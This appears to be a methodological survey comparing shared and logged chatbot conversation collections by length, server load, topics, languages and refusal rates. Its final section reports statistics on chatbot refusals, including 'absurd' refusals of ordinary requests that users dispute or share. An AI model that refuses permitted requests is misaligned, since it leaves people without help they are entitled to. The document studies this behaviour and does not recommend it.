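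Llama 2's tokenizer splits Chinese and Russian text into more tokens than English text with the same content. Nearly half of the turns in the first WildChat dataset are in languages other than English, compared with under a tenth in ShareGPT, so the tokenizer may account for some of WildChat's lead in tokens.

Newer models also tend to write longer replies, which makes older and newer collections hard to compare. The average reply has 348 tokens in ShareGPT, which ends in 2023, and 1,115 in ShareChat, which ends in October 2025. The models' age probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because extending WildChat to July 2025 raised its average reply only from 441 tokens to 520. Reply length also depends on the product. In ShareChat, ChatGPT's replies average 1,230 tokens, about twice as many as Claude's 576 and Perplexity's 573.

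Models that reason in writing before they answer also make reply lengths harder to compare. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, analysed traffic on Alibaba's cloud service and found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text could be four times as long as its answers on average. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) examined a dataset of reasoning questions in which 45% of responses exceeded 5,000 tokens, although most prompts had only 50 to 150. Researchers comparing reply lengths in recent collections should therefore check whether the counts include reasoning.

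### The closest like-for-like comparison

Biswas and Lin come closest to a like-for-like comparison. They counted reply pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, in English conversations from ShareChat and WildChat. A conversation with n complete turns has n − 1 reply pairs, so conversations in which the user never replied are excluded. ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations average 7.5 pairs (median 3), while WildChat's average 3.3 (median 2). The medians differ by only one pair, so much of the gap between the averages comes from a minority of very long shared conversations.

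These figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. One-turn conversations contribute no pairs, so

average pairs = (average turns − 1) / share of conversations with more than one turn.

For the first WildChat, the formula gives 1.54 / 0.41, or about 3.8, not far from 3.3. ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations average 5.28 turns. Rearranging the formula gives 4.28 / 7.5, which suggests that about 57% of them have more than one turn. This is an estimate because Biswas and Lin used only part of the collection.

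Besides how researchers obtained them, the two groups differ in location, model version, reply format and how easily users could resume a conversation. Biswas and Lin limited WildChat to users in the United States but took English conversations in ShareChat from anywhere. The two collections cover different model versions and store replies in different formats. ShareChat's ChatGPT users could also return to saved conversations more easily than WildChat's visitors, who had no account. The ShareChat users seem to have done so, because Yan and colleagues found that they took 26 minutes on average to send their next message, even with the slowest 1% removed.

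The number of turns can depend more on the product than on whether users shared the conversation. In ShareChat, Gemini conversations average 11.2 reply pairs and Grok conversations 6.2, but Perplexity conversations average 1.6, fewer than WildChat's. Perplexity works much like a search engine, which people often leave once they have an answer.

### Why shared conversations might be longer

Users may prefer to share long conversations because they put more work into them, or because a long conversation has more chances to produce something worth showing. In terms of the selection formula, s(x) would rise with the number of turns. If the chance of sharing is proportional to the number of turns n, then

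average turns among shared conversations = (average of n²) / (average of n).

In an invented set of 100 conversations, 60 have one turn, 30 have three and 10 have ten. The average is 2.5 turns, about the same as in the first WildChat, and the average of the squared number of turns is 13.3. If the chance of sharing a conversation were proportional to its number of turns, the shared conversations would average 13.3 / 2.5, or 5.3 turns, about the same as ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations. Sharing in proportion to length could therefore produce the entire gap between the two datasets.

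However, one-turn conversations would then make up only 24% of the shared ones in this example, while the estimate above implies about 43% for ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations. People evidently share many single answers too, so any preference for long conversations is probably weaker than in the example.

The rival explanation is that logged conversations are unusually short because a free anonymous site attracts people with a single request. Biswas and Lin still find a gap after excluding one-turn conversations, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But such a site may also attract tasks that take two or three turns instead of ten. The site's design also affects conversation length. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 1.2 turns in a set of 33,000 model comparisons from Chatbot Arena, compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

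Conversations from more ordinary services support the rival explanation. In *BurstGPT*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2024) recorded the lengths and times of requests to OpenAI models through a regional provider with more than 3,000 users. Just over 35% of the conversations had a single request, the median was two, and three quarters had four or fewer. The median is the same as ShareChat's, even though these users didn't pick conversations to share.

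Donated histories provide stronger evidence. The ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected average about 6.0 turns per conversation. If they counted turns the same way, that is more than ShareChat's average, even though donors handed over their whole history. The study excluded occasional users, who may have shorter conversations. Still, long conversations seem to be common in ChatGPT, so much of the gap between ShareChat and WildChat probably reflects WildChat's unusual site rather than people's choice of what to share.

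### ShareGPT as a test load for servers

Engineers use ShareGPT to test how quickly a server can answer many users at once, so the length of its conversations can affect how many machines a company thinks it needs. A server processes the prompt and then writes the reply one token at a time, and both steps take longer with more text. The example speed test in the documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, uses a ShareGPT file. The test's ten requests contain 1,369 input tokens in total, about 137 each.

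The test script uses only the first two messages of each conversation, according to *ShareGPT implementation*, a discussion on vLLM's forum. The first message becomes the prompt, and the length of the second determines how long a reply the script requests, unless the engineer sets another length. In a copy of the code on Glama, the default limits also exclude prompts or replies under 4 tokens, prompts over 1,024 tokens, and pairs over 2,048 tokens in total. These limits would remove the longest requests, since 1% of ShareGPT's opening prompts had more than about 3,264 tokens in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*.

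Ignoring later turns matters even more, because a chatbot normally receives the whole conversation again with each new message. If every turn has u user tokens and c chatbot tokens, the input at turn k is

k × u + (k − 1) × c.

With ShareGPT's averages of 94 tokens per prompt and 348 per reply, the input grows from 94 tokens in the first turn to 1,420 in the fourth. The server writes almost four times as much as it receives in the first turn, but over all four turns it receives about 3,000 tokens and writes about 1,400. A server can save work by keeping its calculations for the earlier text, but a test of only first exchanges can't measure how well it does this.

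The person who started the forum discussion complained that the test gives unrealistic proportions of input to output. They also noticed that some conversations in the file begin with a message from the chatbot. This may be because long conversations were cut up, since a piece from the middle can begin with either speaker. For these conversations, the script uses the chatbot's text as the prompt and bases the length of the reply on the user's message.

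Traffic from working services differs from ShareGPT mainly in its inputs. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests to a commercial marketplace for language models. Very long prompts were much more common than in BurstGPT's older records, but most replies still had at most 300 tokens, similar to ShareGPT. *GORGO* (2026) compared logged collections with a dataset modelled on a week of production traffic. The average request had 2,925 tokens in WildChat-4.8M and about six times as many in the production-based dataset, where requests from the same user also repeated earlier text far more often. A logged collection can therefore be as unrepresentative of production traffic as a shared one.

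The difference is greatest for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports on about 2.2 million requests over four days. The median request had 50,000 to 100,000 input tokens, over a thousand times ShareGPT's median of 42, but produced only 200 to 500 output tokens. A server that performs well on ShareGPT's short prompts may therefore perform badly with agents, even if the replies are equally long.

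A test can use realistic request lengths and still underestimate the capacity a service needs. Xiang and colleagues describe the standard method as combining a dataset such as ShareGPT with randomly generated arrival times. They compared it with a method that imitates individual customers, each with their own typical request lengths and busy periods. They used both to estimate how many copies of a model a service needed to handle 30,000 real requests in ten minutes. For one set of speed targets, the estimate was 12 copies with the standard method and 25 with the customer-based method. The service actually needed about 24.

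In this experiment, the standard method's error came from treating requests as independent, when a few large customers can send many similar requests at once. The method used the real request lengths, so ShareGPT's lengths didn't cause the error. An engineer who replaced ShareGPT's lengths with accurate ones but kept the random arrival times could still buy half as many machines as needed.

ShareGPT can still supply the text for a test if the lengths and arrival times come from real traffic. Wang and colleagues cut ShareGPT prompts to match the lengths in their own records, and Zhang and colleagues' test generator can also use ShareGPT text. Engineers can also replay recorded traffic. NVIDIA's *Profile with BurstGPT Traces* explains how to do this with BurstGPT. The test tool for SGLang, another program for running models, can replay multi-turn conversations.

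Engineers should also measure how much compute requests take on the model they plan to run. *Denoising Surface* tested a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens together instead of writing them one by one. ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M have the same median prompt length, but the median compute needed to answer a request was more than twice as high for one dataset as for the other.

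## Comparing topics and languages

Topics are harder to count than turns or tokens because someone must first define them. Researchers can compare the topics of two collections only if both counts use the same categories, the same unit (a message, a first turn or a whole conversation), the same languages and the same period. Few published figures meet all four conditions. Even two counts of the same dataset can differ enough to look like counts of different datasets.

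### Two accounts of WildChat

Zhao and colleagues classified the first turns of 1,000 English WildChat conversations with a small model trained to reproduce GPT-4's judgements. It put 61.9% of them under "assisting/creative writing", 13.6% under analysis and explaining decisions, 6.7% under coding, 6.3% under factual information and 6.1% under mathematics.

The Washington Post's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, published in August 2024, draws on nearly 200,000 English conversations from WildChat. The reporters looked only at the first prompt each user sent each day, which left nearly 40,000 conversations, and sorted a random sample of 458 by hand. Willison, a programmer they interviewed, lists the results in a blog post of the same name: 21% creative writing and role-play, 18% homework, 17% search and other inquiries, 15% work or business, and 7% coding.

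Chance can't explain the gap between 61.9% and 21%, since the margins of error are only about three and four percentage points. The two counts agree on coding, which probably meant much the same thing to both teams. But the classifier's writing category covers any help with writing, so it probably includes many school essays and work emails that the reporters counted as homework or work.

Categories may not explain the whole difference, though. Even if every homework and work request in the Post's sample had asked for a piece of writing, the three categories together would reach only 54%. Some of the remaining difference may come from how each sample counts use. A user who starts twenty stories in one day can count up to twenty times in a sample of conversations, but only once if the reporters take one prompt per user per day. The classifier may also have made mistakes.

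The first figure therefore does not mean that 62% of WildChat is creative writing. Both figures also leave out all conversations in other languages, and Chinese and Russian alone account for a quarter of WildChat's turns.

### The Post's study of shared conversations

The Post studied shared ChatGPT conversations in November 2025 (De Vynck and Merrill, *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*). The newspaper downloaded 93,268 conversations from the Internet Archive, using a list of links that the researcher Henk Van Ess had compiled. De Vynck and Merrill analysed the 47,000 that were mainly in English, which dated from June 2024 to August 2025.

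Human reviewers sorted a random sample of 500 conversations by topic. The Post then used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 to classify 2,000 conversations, including those 500. It followed methods OpenAI had published for two of its own studies, one on emotional use of ChatGPT and one on what people use it for.

About 10% of the conversations were emotional, with users discussing their feelings, asking ChatGPT about its own beliefs or emotions, or addressing it romantically or by a nickname. More than 10% covered abstract subjects such as politics, theoretical physics or the nature of reality. De Vynck and Merrill give a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for the sample of 500, but this applies to shares near 50%. For a share of 10%, the margin is about 2.6 points in that sample and about 1.3 in the sample of 2,000, so sample size is a minor concern.

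The Post also compared its results with OpenAI's study of ordinary ChatGPT use. Abstract discussions, factual lookups and practical tasks each made up a larger share of the shared conversations than of OpenAI's sample, so other kinds of request must have made up a smaller share. ShareChat's figures, discussed below, suggest that writing is one of them.

### OpenAI's records as a benchmark

For OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to assign each sampled message one of 24 labels, based on the message and the conversation before it. They then grouped the labels into seven topics.

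The topic names don't always make clear what they contain. According to OpenAI's published data dictionary, requests for recipes count as Seeking Information, while requests for fitness advice count as Practical Guidance. Translation belongs to Writing, and mathematics belongs to Technical Help along with programming. Fiction is part of Writing but role-play is part of Self-Expression, so the Post's category of "creative writing and role-play" has no equivalent among the seven topics.

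Sherwood News reports that the sample contained about a million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. Because it covered only logged-in adults on consumer plans, it provides little evidence about chatbots that employers provide.

Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing together made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. Practical Guidance accounted for 28.3%, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24% over about a year, while Writing fell from 36% to 24%. Tutoring, a part of Practical Guidance, made up about a tenth of messages.

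OpenAI also divides messages by what the user wanted from the chatbot: 49% were Asking, 40% were Doing and 11% were Expressing. The Expressing figure isn't comparable to the Post's 10% for emotional conversations, although the two are similar in size. A request for advice after a breakup counts as Asking, even if the conversation is emotional, and small talk can count as Expressing.

The units also differ, because OpenAI counts messages and the Post counts conversations. In an invented example, 2% of messages are emotional and every conversation has five user messages. If the emotional messages were scattered at random, the share of conversations with at least one would be

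1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

In reality, emotional messages probably cluster in the same conversations, so the difference would be smaller. Still, a reader who compared the 2% with the 9.6% would think one group of users was almost five times as emotional as the other, when both figures describe the same messages. Even OpenAI's own summaries describe the three main topics as a share of "conversations", although the classifier labelled individual messages.

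OpenAI now regularly publishes similar statistics as OpenAI Signals, based on 100,000 messages a month classified with the instructions from the 2025 study. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. Researchers can download the monthly figures, which *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) licenses for reuse.

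*Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Practical Guidance leads the latest figures with 28.1% of messages and that coding help accounts for 4.6%, though the 4.6% may refer to the whole Technical Help topic. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) puts Writing at 21.4% and reports that the share of work-related requests has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that Seeking Information makes up about a fifth, roughly the same as Writing.

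The study and Signals give different shares for Writing in mid-2024, 36% and 34% respectively. With 100,000 messages a month, the margin of error for such a share is only about 0.3 points, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI drew or classified the messages. Southern also notes that Signals shows a smaller increase in Seeking Information than OpenAI's earlier data did. Researchers should therefore measure change within one series. Joining the two would show Seeking Information falling from 24% in mid-2025 to about 20% in September 2026, a drop that may come from the switch between series.

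The collection period matters too, because a new feature can change what people ask for. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests reached 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026, after the company released a new image generator in April. Comparing that figure with ShareChat, which ends in October 2025, would make multimedia requests look under-represented among shared conversations even if people shared them as readily as other requests.

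### Topics in ShareChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Yan and colleagues classified every user message in ShareChat with the same 24 labels as OpenAI and almost the same instructions, then grouped the labels under the same seven names. This makes ShareChat the easiest public collection to compare with OpenAI's records, although the classifier was a different and fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Seeking Information was the largest topic, with an average of 39.6% across the five platforms, followed by Other/Unknown at 19.0% and Technical Help at 12.4%. Topic shares differed widely between platforms. Seeking Information made up 63.3% of messages to Perplexity, 42.8% to Grok, 38.3% to Gemini and 34.2% to ChatGPT. Claude had the largest share of Technical Help, at 17.0%, and Grok had the largest share of multimedia requests, at 4.4%.

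The 39.6% seems to be a simple average of the five platforms, so Claude counts as much as ChatGPT despite having far fewer conversations. Weighting the platforms by number of turns would give about 36%. ChatGPT's 34.2% is the right figure to compare with OpenAI's records.

Yan and colleagues suggest that users choose each platform for its perceived strengths. This is plausible, especially for Perplexity, but the data also cover different periods. Grok's conversations begin in December 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's. People may also have different reasons for sharing from each platform. Someone might share a Perplexity page for its list of sources and a Claude page for its code, even if they use both for the same things.

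Zheng and colleagues derived the topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M from the messages themselves. They took the user messages from 100,000 English conversations and discarded those with fewer than 32 or more than 1,536 characters. A program turned each remaining message into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to messages with similar meanings. An algorithm then divided the messages into 20 clusters, and GPT-4 described the topic of each cluster from the 100 messages nearest its centre.

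Most of the messages concerned coding and software, which took up five of the 20 clusters. Two other clusters contained many near-identical messages built from a template, which scripts may have submitted in bulk. Zheng and colleagues caution that the result might not reflect the topics people bring to chatbots in the real world. Their length limits also affect the result by removing short follow-ups, such as "make it longer", and many requests to edit a long text.

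Clusters help show what a collection contains, but they are hard to compare across collections. If Zheng and colleagues had applied the same method to WildChat, the algorithm would have drawn different boundaries, and a cluster about coding in one collection might include mathematics in the other. Even so, coding dominates LMSYS-Chat-1M but accounts for about 7% of first requests in WildChat, and that gap is probably too large for method alone to explain. Both are logged collections from free websites, so logging doesn't produce a typical mix of topics. The difference more likely comes from the visitors to the LMSYS site, many of them hobbyists and researchers testing models.

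The table compares how each team counted topics.

| Source | Conversations | Unit | Languages | Period | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | WildChat | First turn | English | Apr 2023–May 2024 | Those of an existing classifier |
| The Washington Post | WildChat | First prompt per user per day | English | Within Apr 2023–May 2024 | The reporters' own |
| Zheng and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Message of 32–1,536 characters | English | Apr–Aug 2023 | 20 clusters |
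| De Vynck and Merrill | Shared ChatGPT conversations | Conversation | English | June 2024–Aug 2025 | Human review and OpenAI's methods |
| Yan and colleagues | ShareChat | Message | All | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | OpenAI's seven topics |
| Chatterji and colleagues | OpenAI's records | Message | All | May 2024–June 2025 | OpenAI's seven topics |

### Estimating how over-represented a topic is

Dividing a topic's share in a shared collection by its share in the provider's records gives an estimate of how over-represented it is. A ratio of 2 means that the topic is twice as common among shared messages as in ordinary use. In the notation of the selection formula, with p(x) for ordinary use, s(x) for sharing and d(x) for discovery, the ratio is

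s(x)d(x) / Σ p(y)s(y)d(y).

This is the chance that a message of kind x reaches the collection, divided by the average chance for all messages.

ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations and OpenAI's 2025 study match best because they cover the same product and use the same unit and categories. Their periods overlap only partly, since the ShareChat conversations run from May 2023 to August 2025. The category shares in OpenAI's study also changed a lot over the year it covered, so it is safer to calculate the ratio with both the earliest and latest values.

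| Topic | ShareChat, ChatGPT only | OpenAI, mid-2024 | OpenAI, mid-2025 | Ratio with mid-2024 | Ratio with mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking Information | 34.2% | 14% | 24% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Writing | 10.6% | 36% | 24% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Seeking Information is therefore over-represented by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.4, and Writing is under-represented by a factor of more than two. Dividing one ratio by the other cancels the average and compares the two topics directly. A message seeking information was about three times as likely to reach ShareChat as a request for writing using the mid-2025 values, and about eight times as likely using the mid-2024 values.

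Such a difference has plausible explanations. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write an email will usually copy the text and send it, so they have no need to share the conversation. Someone who looks up a fact may post a link to the conversation in an online discussion to support a point, which makes an archive more likely to save the page. The first explanation concerns s(x) and the second partly concerns d(x), but the ratio can't separate them.

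Classification errors are a more serious problem. Yan and colleagues checked their classifier on 100 English messages, and it agreed with the human labels on 82. The gap between 34.2% and 24% is about ten percentage points, so errors could explain all of it if the classifier wrongly moved ten more messages in every hundred into Seeking Information than out of it. Most of its errors would have to go in that direction, but the boundary between Seeking Information and Practical Guidance is fine. The classifier's instructions give "How do black holes work?" as an example of tutoring, which belongs to Practical Guidance, and "What is regenerative agriculture?" as an example of a request for specific information.

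The Post's results make this explanation less likely. It used human reviewers and GPT-5, a much stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B, and still found more factual lookups than OpenAI had reported. However, both teams got their links from the Internet Archive, and their ChatGPT conversations come from overlapping periods, so they probably analysed many of the same pages. The Post's results are therefore useful for checking the classification, but they aren't independent evidence about what people share.

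The ratio also can't show which messages within a topic people wanted to share, because they share whole conversations. If a user shares a long conversation for one striking answer, the collection also includes all the questions around it, so a topic that often comes up in long conversations will look over-represented. A ratio near 1 doesn't show that the shared messages on a topic are typical. For example, people might share coding conversations at the average rate but pick only those in which the code worked.

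Existing data could provide a better estimate. ShareChat has timestamps for almost all its ChatGPT turns, and Signals has monthly topic shares from July 2024. A researcher could calculate a ratio for each month, which would largely solve the mismatch in periods. They could also have one model classify a sample of ShareChat messages using OpenAI's full instructions, with people checking some of the classifications in several languages, to show how much the results depend on the classifier. Anyone who uses such ratios to correct a collection's topic mix should take these steps first, because any errors in the ratios would otherwise carry over into the correction.

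### Languages

The language figures are easier to compare, although the last row of this table is based on conversations and the others on turns. The first three rows come from Zhao and colleagues, and the last comes from Yan and colleagues.

| Collection | Route | Unit | English | Largest other languages listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Shared | Turn | 92.4% | French 1.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Logged | Turn | 78.0% | Russian 2.8%, Chinese 2.5% |
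| WildChat, first full release | Logged | Turn | 52.9% | Chinese 13.4%, Russian 11.6% |
| ShareChat | Shared | Conversation | 61.8% | Japanese 18.0%, others under 3% each |

The table leaves out some common languages because Zhao and colleagues list only six and combine the rest. For example, Portuguese is the most common language after English in LMSYS-Chat-1M by Zheng and colleagues' count of conversations, but the table includes it in the 11.3% of turns in other languages.

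The number of languages is a poor measure of diversity. Zhao and colleagues counted 65 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zheng and colleagues, using different detection software, counted 154. The language of a short message is easy to misidentify, and a single error can add a language to the total. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted only languages with more than 100 user prompts, which keeps most such errors out of the total. ShareChat has 95 languages, more than WildChat, but its conversations are less evenly spread across them, with two languages accounting for about 80%.

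OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active adult users in June 2026 mainly used a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. These figures count users rather than turns or conversations, and they are more recent than any of the four collections, so the comparison is inexact. But a dataset in which 92% of turns are in English clearly doesn't represent today's ChatGPT users.

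Sharing alone can't explain the differences in the table. English makes up 92% and 62% of the two shared collections, and 78% and 53% of the two logged ones, so one logged collection has a higher percentage of English than one of the shared collections.

Much of WildChat's mix of languages comes from who used it. Russian internet addresses account for 15.6% of its data, and addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong for 14.6%. These figures are close to the shares of its conversation turns that are in Russian and Chinese. The variety of languages is partly a result of where ChatGPT was unavailable, and WildChat's Russian and Chinese users may differ from people who use a chatbot designed for their own market.

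Location only partly explains which language visitors use, however. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together account for only 27% of WildChat's data, about half of English's share. Many visitors elsewhere must have written in English, perhaps because they were working on code or expected better answers. The same may have happened on the LMSYS site. Its default model, Vicuna, was trained on ShareGPT, which is almost entirely in English, so visitors who got a poor reply in their own language had a reason to switch to English.

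Someone may have removed conversations with non-Latin letters from ShareGPT before Zhao and colleagues obtained their copy. Russian accounts for 0.00% of its turns, or at most about 16 of 330,239, and Chinese for 0.19%. Few people in Russia or China could use ChatGPT when users were sharing these conversations, and the browser extension may have spread mainly among English speakers. But Russian and Chinese speakers live in many other countries, and the near absence of Russian is hard to explain by audience alone. Comparing the copy with the earliest surviving download would show whether conversations were removed. Until then, ShareGPT is not a reliable source for estimating which languages people shared conversations in.

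ShareChat's large share of Japanese needs a different explanation, because Yan and colleagues describe no step that would have favoured one language. Japanese conversations are at least six times as common in ShareChat as conversations in Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, which each make up less than 3%. Among ChatGPT's users in 2026, Japanese ranks behind all three. Japanese conversations must therefore have been several times as likely as Spanish ones to enter the collection, unless Japanese users have far more conversations each or the ranking changed greatly after ShareChat was collected.

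Japanese users may share conversations more often, or they may post their links in places that the Internet Archive covers especially well. For many links, sharetrawl records how its maintainers found them, which could help distinguish these explanations. If Japanese were common among links from the Internet Archive but rare among those from forums and code repositories, the archive's coverage would be the more likely explanation.

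Language can also distort comparisons of topics. Yan and colleagues validated their topic classifier only on English messages, yet 38% of ShareChat's conversations are mainly in other languages. If the classifier is less accurate in Japanese, its errors could shift the topic shares for the whole collection. Researchers comparing ShareChat with an English-only study, such as either of the Post's, should therefore recalculate ShareChat's topic shares from its English conversations alone.

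## Comparing refusals and harmful content

Shared and logged collections could differ in how often the chatbot refuses to help and how often the user or the chatbot writes something harmful, because users may consider both before sharing a conversation. A conversation's topic doesn't show either one. Researchers have measured harmful content in all the main public collections, but they have measured refusals much less, and mostly in logged data.

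### How researchers count refusals

The easiest way to count refusals is to search replies for typical phrases. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), a study of false answers by language models, used a list that included "don't know", "cannot" and "unable". The researchers checked matches by hand and found that the list slightly overcounted refusals, because such phrases also occur in other contexts, such as the song title "Can't Hold Me Down". A list can also miss refusals with unusual wording, such as a reply that politely changes the subject, and it only works in the languages it covers.

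Another method is to have a language model judge each reply. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) did this for the first reply in each conversation, using parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Two judge models agreed on 89% of the replies that both labelled. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because two judges that each called 16% of replies refusals at random would agree on 73%.

Refusals also have different causes. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes refusals because the model should not help, for example with something illegal, from refusals because it cannot, for example because it has no access to recent news. Four people sorted 501 refusals into more detailed categories, and all four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases. The researchers had deliberately chosen unusual cases, so ordinary refusals are probably easier to sort, but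 many chatbots don't give a reason for refusing.

The distinction matters when the collections come from different years. A chatbot that can't search the web or draw declines requests that a later version can carry out. ShareGPT ends in 2023 and ShareChat in October 2025, so a lower refusal rate in ShareChat could just mean that the products gained new features.

### Why sharing could change the refusal rate

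Refusals could be rarer in shared conversations than in logged usage, because someone who wanted a piece of code has little reason to publish a conversation that didn't produce it. They could also be more common, because some refusals are absurd enough to post. The *sharetrawl* maintainers write that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". In the selection formula, s(x) would then be low for ordinary refusals and high for absurd ones.

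Users can also try again after a refusal. Chatbot responses are partly random, so the same model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Kireyev found one request that appeared word for word in ten WildChat conversations with the same version of GPT-4, which refused nine times and complied once. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time, and a user keeps starting new conversations until it complies. The log will contain, on average, one refusal for every success. If the user shares only the successful conversation, the shared collection will contain none of the refusals, even though the user didn't mean to hide them.

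The requests themselves probably differ too. In an invented example, a model refuses 30% of risky requests and 1% of all others. If 5% of requests in a logged collection are risky, its refusal rate is

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 2.5%.

If only 2% of requests in a shared collection are risky, its refusal rate is about 1.6%. That is a third lower than the rate in the logged data, even though the model treats requests the same way in both and users did not avoid sharing refusals.

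Changes in what people ask for can have a large effect on refusal rates. The version of GPT-4 released in November 2023 refused 8.4% of the WildChat requests that Kireyev examined from that month, but 25.4% of those from March 2024. Kireyev's controls for the content and riskiness of the requests accounted for the increase, so users had probably begun to make different kinds of requests.

Versions of the same model also refuse similar requests at different rates. Among the riskiest tenth of requests, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11%, the November 2023 version 42% and the January 2024 version 26%. A fair comparison of shared and logged conversations would therefore have to match both the requests and the model versions.

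### Measured refusal rates

Biswas and Lin come closest to measuring refusals in both kinds of source. They searched for phrases that signal a refusal and found them in 2,159 of 368,644 reply pairs from ShareChat and WildChat, or about 0.6%. A reviewer checked roughly 20 of these and judged 75% of them to be correct detections, which would reduce the rate to about 0.4%. With so few cases checked, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Nobody checked how many refusals the search missed.

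Even without detection errors, 0.6% would underestimate how often chatbots refuse, because reply pairs leave out every refusal that ended a conversation. Kireyev compared what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after it complied with a very similar one. For 7 of the 13 combinations of model and data with enough cases, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. There was no clear effect for the other six.

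The effect on a count of reply pairs can be substantial. Suppose a model refuses 16% of requests, and users write again after 25% of refusals but after 38% of other replies. These values are close to Kireyev's for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The share of refusals among reply pairs is then

(0.16 × 0.25) / (0.16 × 0.25 + 0.84 × 0.38) ≈ 11%.

Biswas and Lin also counted only pairs in which the user responded to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. A reply consisting only of "I can't help with that" contains neither, so this step probably excluded many plain refusals. Their WildChat data came from the public release, which, according to Kireyev, lacks the conversations flagged as harmful. Refusals are most likely in those conversations.

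Samples chosen in other ways give much higher refusal rates. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 WildChat conversations about programming and found at least one refusal in 138 of them, or 30.7%. The selection rules favoured conversations in which the chatbot hadn't simply supplied a program. Many of the requests were for things the models of the time often couldn't do, such as running code or producing something other than text.

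The table shows how much the rate depends on the sample. Kireyev's "risky" requests are first messages that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 0.01 out of 1, so many of them are fairly mild.

| Sample | Unit | Refusals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareChat and WildChat, user responded to a checkable claim | Reply pair | 0.6% | Biswas and Lin |
| WildChat, risky requests to GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | First reply | 16% | Kireyev |
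| LMSYS-Chat-1M, risky requests to Vicuna-13B | First reply | 24% | Kireyev |
| WildChat, selected programming conversations | Conversation | 31% | *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, risky requests to Llama-2-13B-chat | First reply | 68% | Kireyev |

The dataset that von Recum and colleagues assembled does not allow a direct comparison of refusal rates in LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT. It contains 4,894 refusals from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 884 from a copy of ShareGPT, which would be about 0.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.9% of the largest copy of ShareGPT. But the researchers started with a few known refusals, searched for similar replies and kept a limited number of the best matches in each round. The counts therefore depend on how long they searched as well as how many refusals there were.

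Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison of refusal rates in shared and logged conversations, so it is still unknown whether refusals are rarer or more common in shared collections. Biswas and Lin chart reply features by platform, but the platforms differ in their models, users and requests, so a difference between them couldn't be attributed to sharing alone. ShareGPT data may not be enough to settle the question, because developers deleted refusals from some copies before using those copies for training.

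ShareChat would be a better source because it records the model version for ChatGPT conversations. A researcher could pair its opening requests with near-identical WildChat requests to the same version and have one judge model label the replies. At Kireyev's cost of about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, labelling all of ShareChat would cost about $43. The result would be far more informative than any current figure, though it could not separate the effect of sharing from that of the hidden instructions on the ChatGPT website.

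### How users react to refusals

The evidence on what users do after a refusal is better. Biswas and Lin report relative risk ratios, which compare the balance between two reactions with and without a refusal. The ratio for disputing a reply rather than accepting it is 2.36 in ShareChat and 1.55 in WildChat. A ratio of 2.36 means that if users normally dispute one reply for every four they accept, they would dispute about 2.4 for every four when the reply contains a refusal.

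A refusal is associated with an increase of 13 percentage points in the chance of a dispute in ShareChat and about 5 points in WildChat. It is also associated with an increase of about 5 points in users' requests for evidence or confirmation in both datasets.

Biswas and Lin didn't test whether the two ratios for disputes differ, but their published margins of error imply that ShareChat's ratio is about 1.5 times WildChat's (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 2.0). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. False detections could still contribute to it if they are more common in one collection than in the other.

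People may prefer to share conversations in which they argued with the chatbot, because talking it out of a silly refusal makes a better story than giving up. The topic also matters. Refusals are associated with many more disputes when people are looking for information (a ratio of 2.93), but there is no clear effect when they want technical help. Seeking information is the largest topic in ShareChat, so ShareChat's higher ratio may partly reflect what people were asking about.

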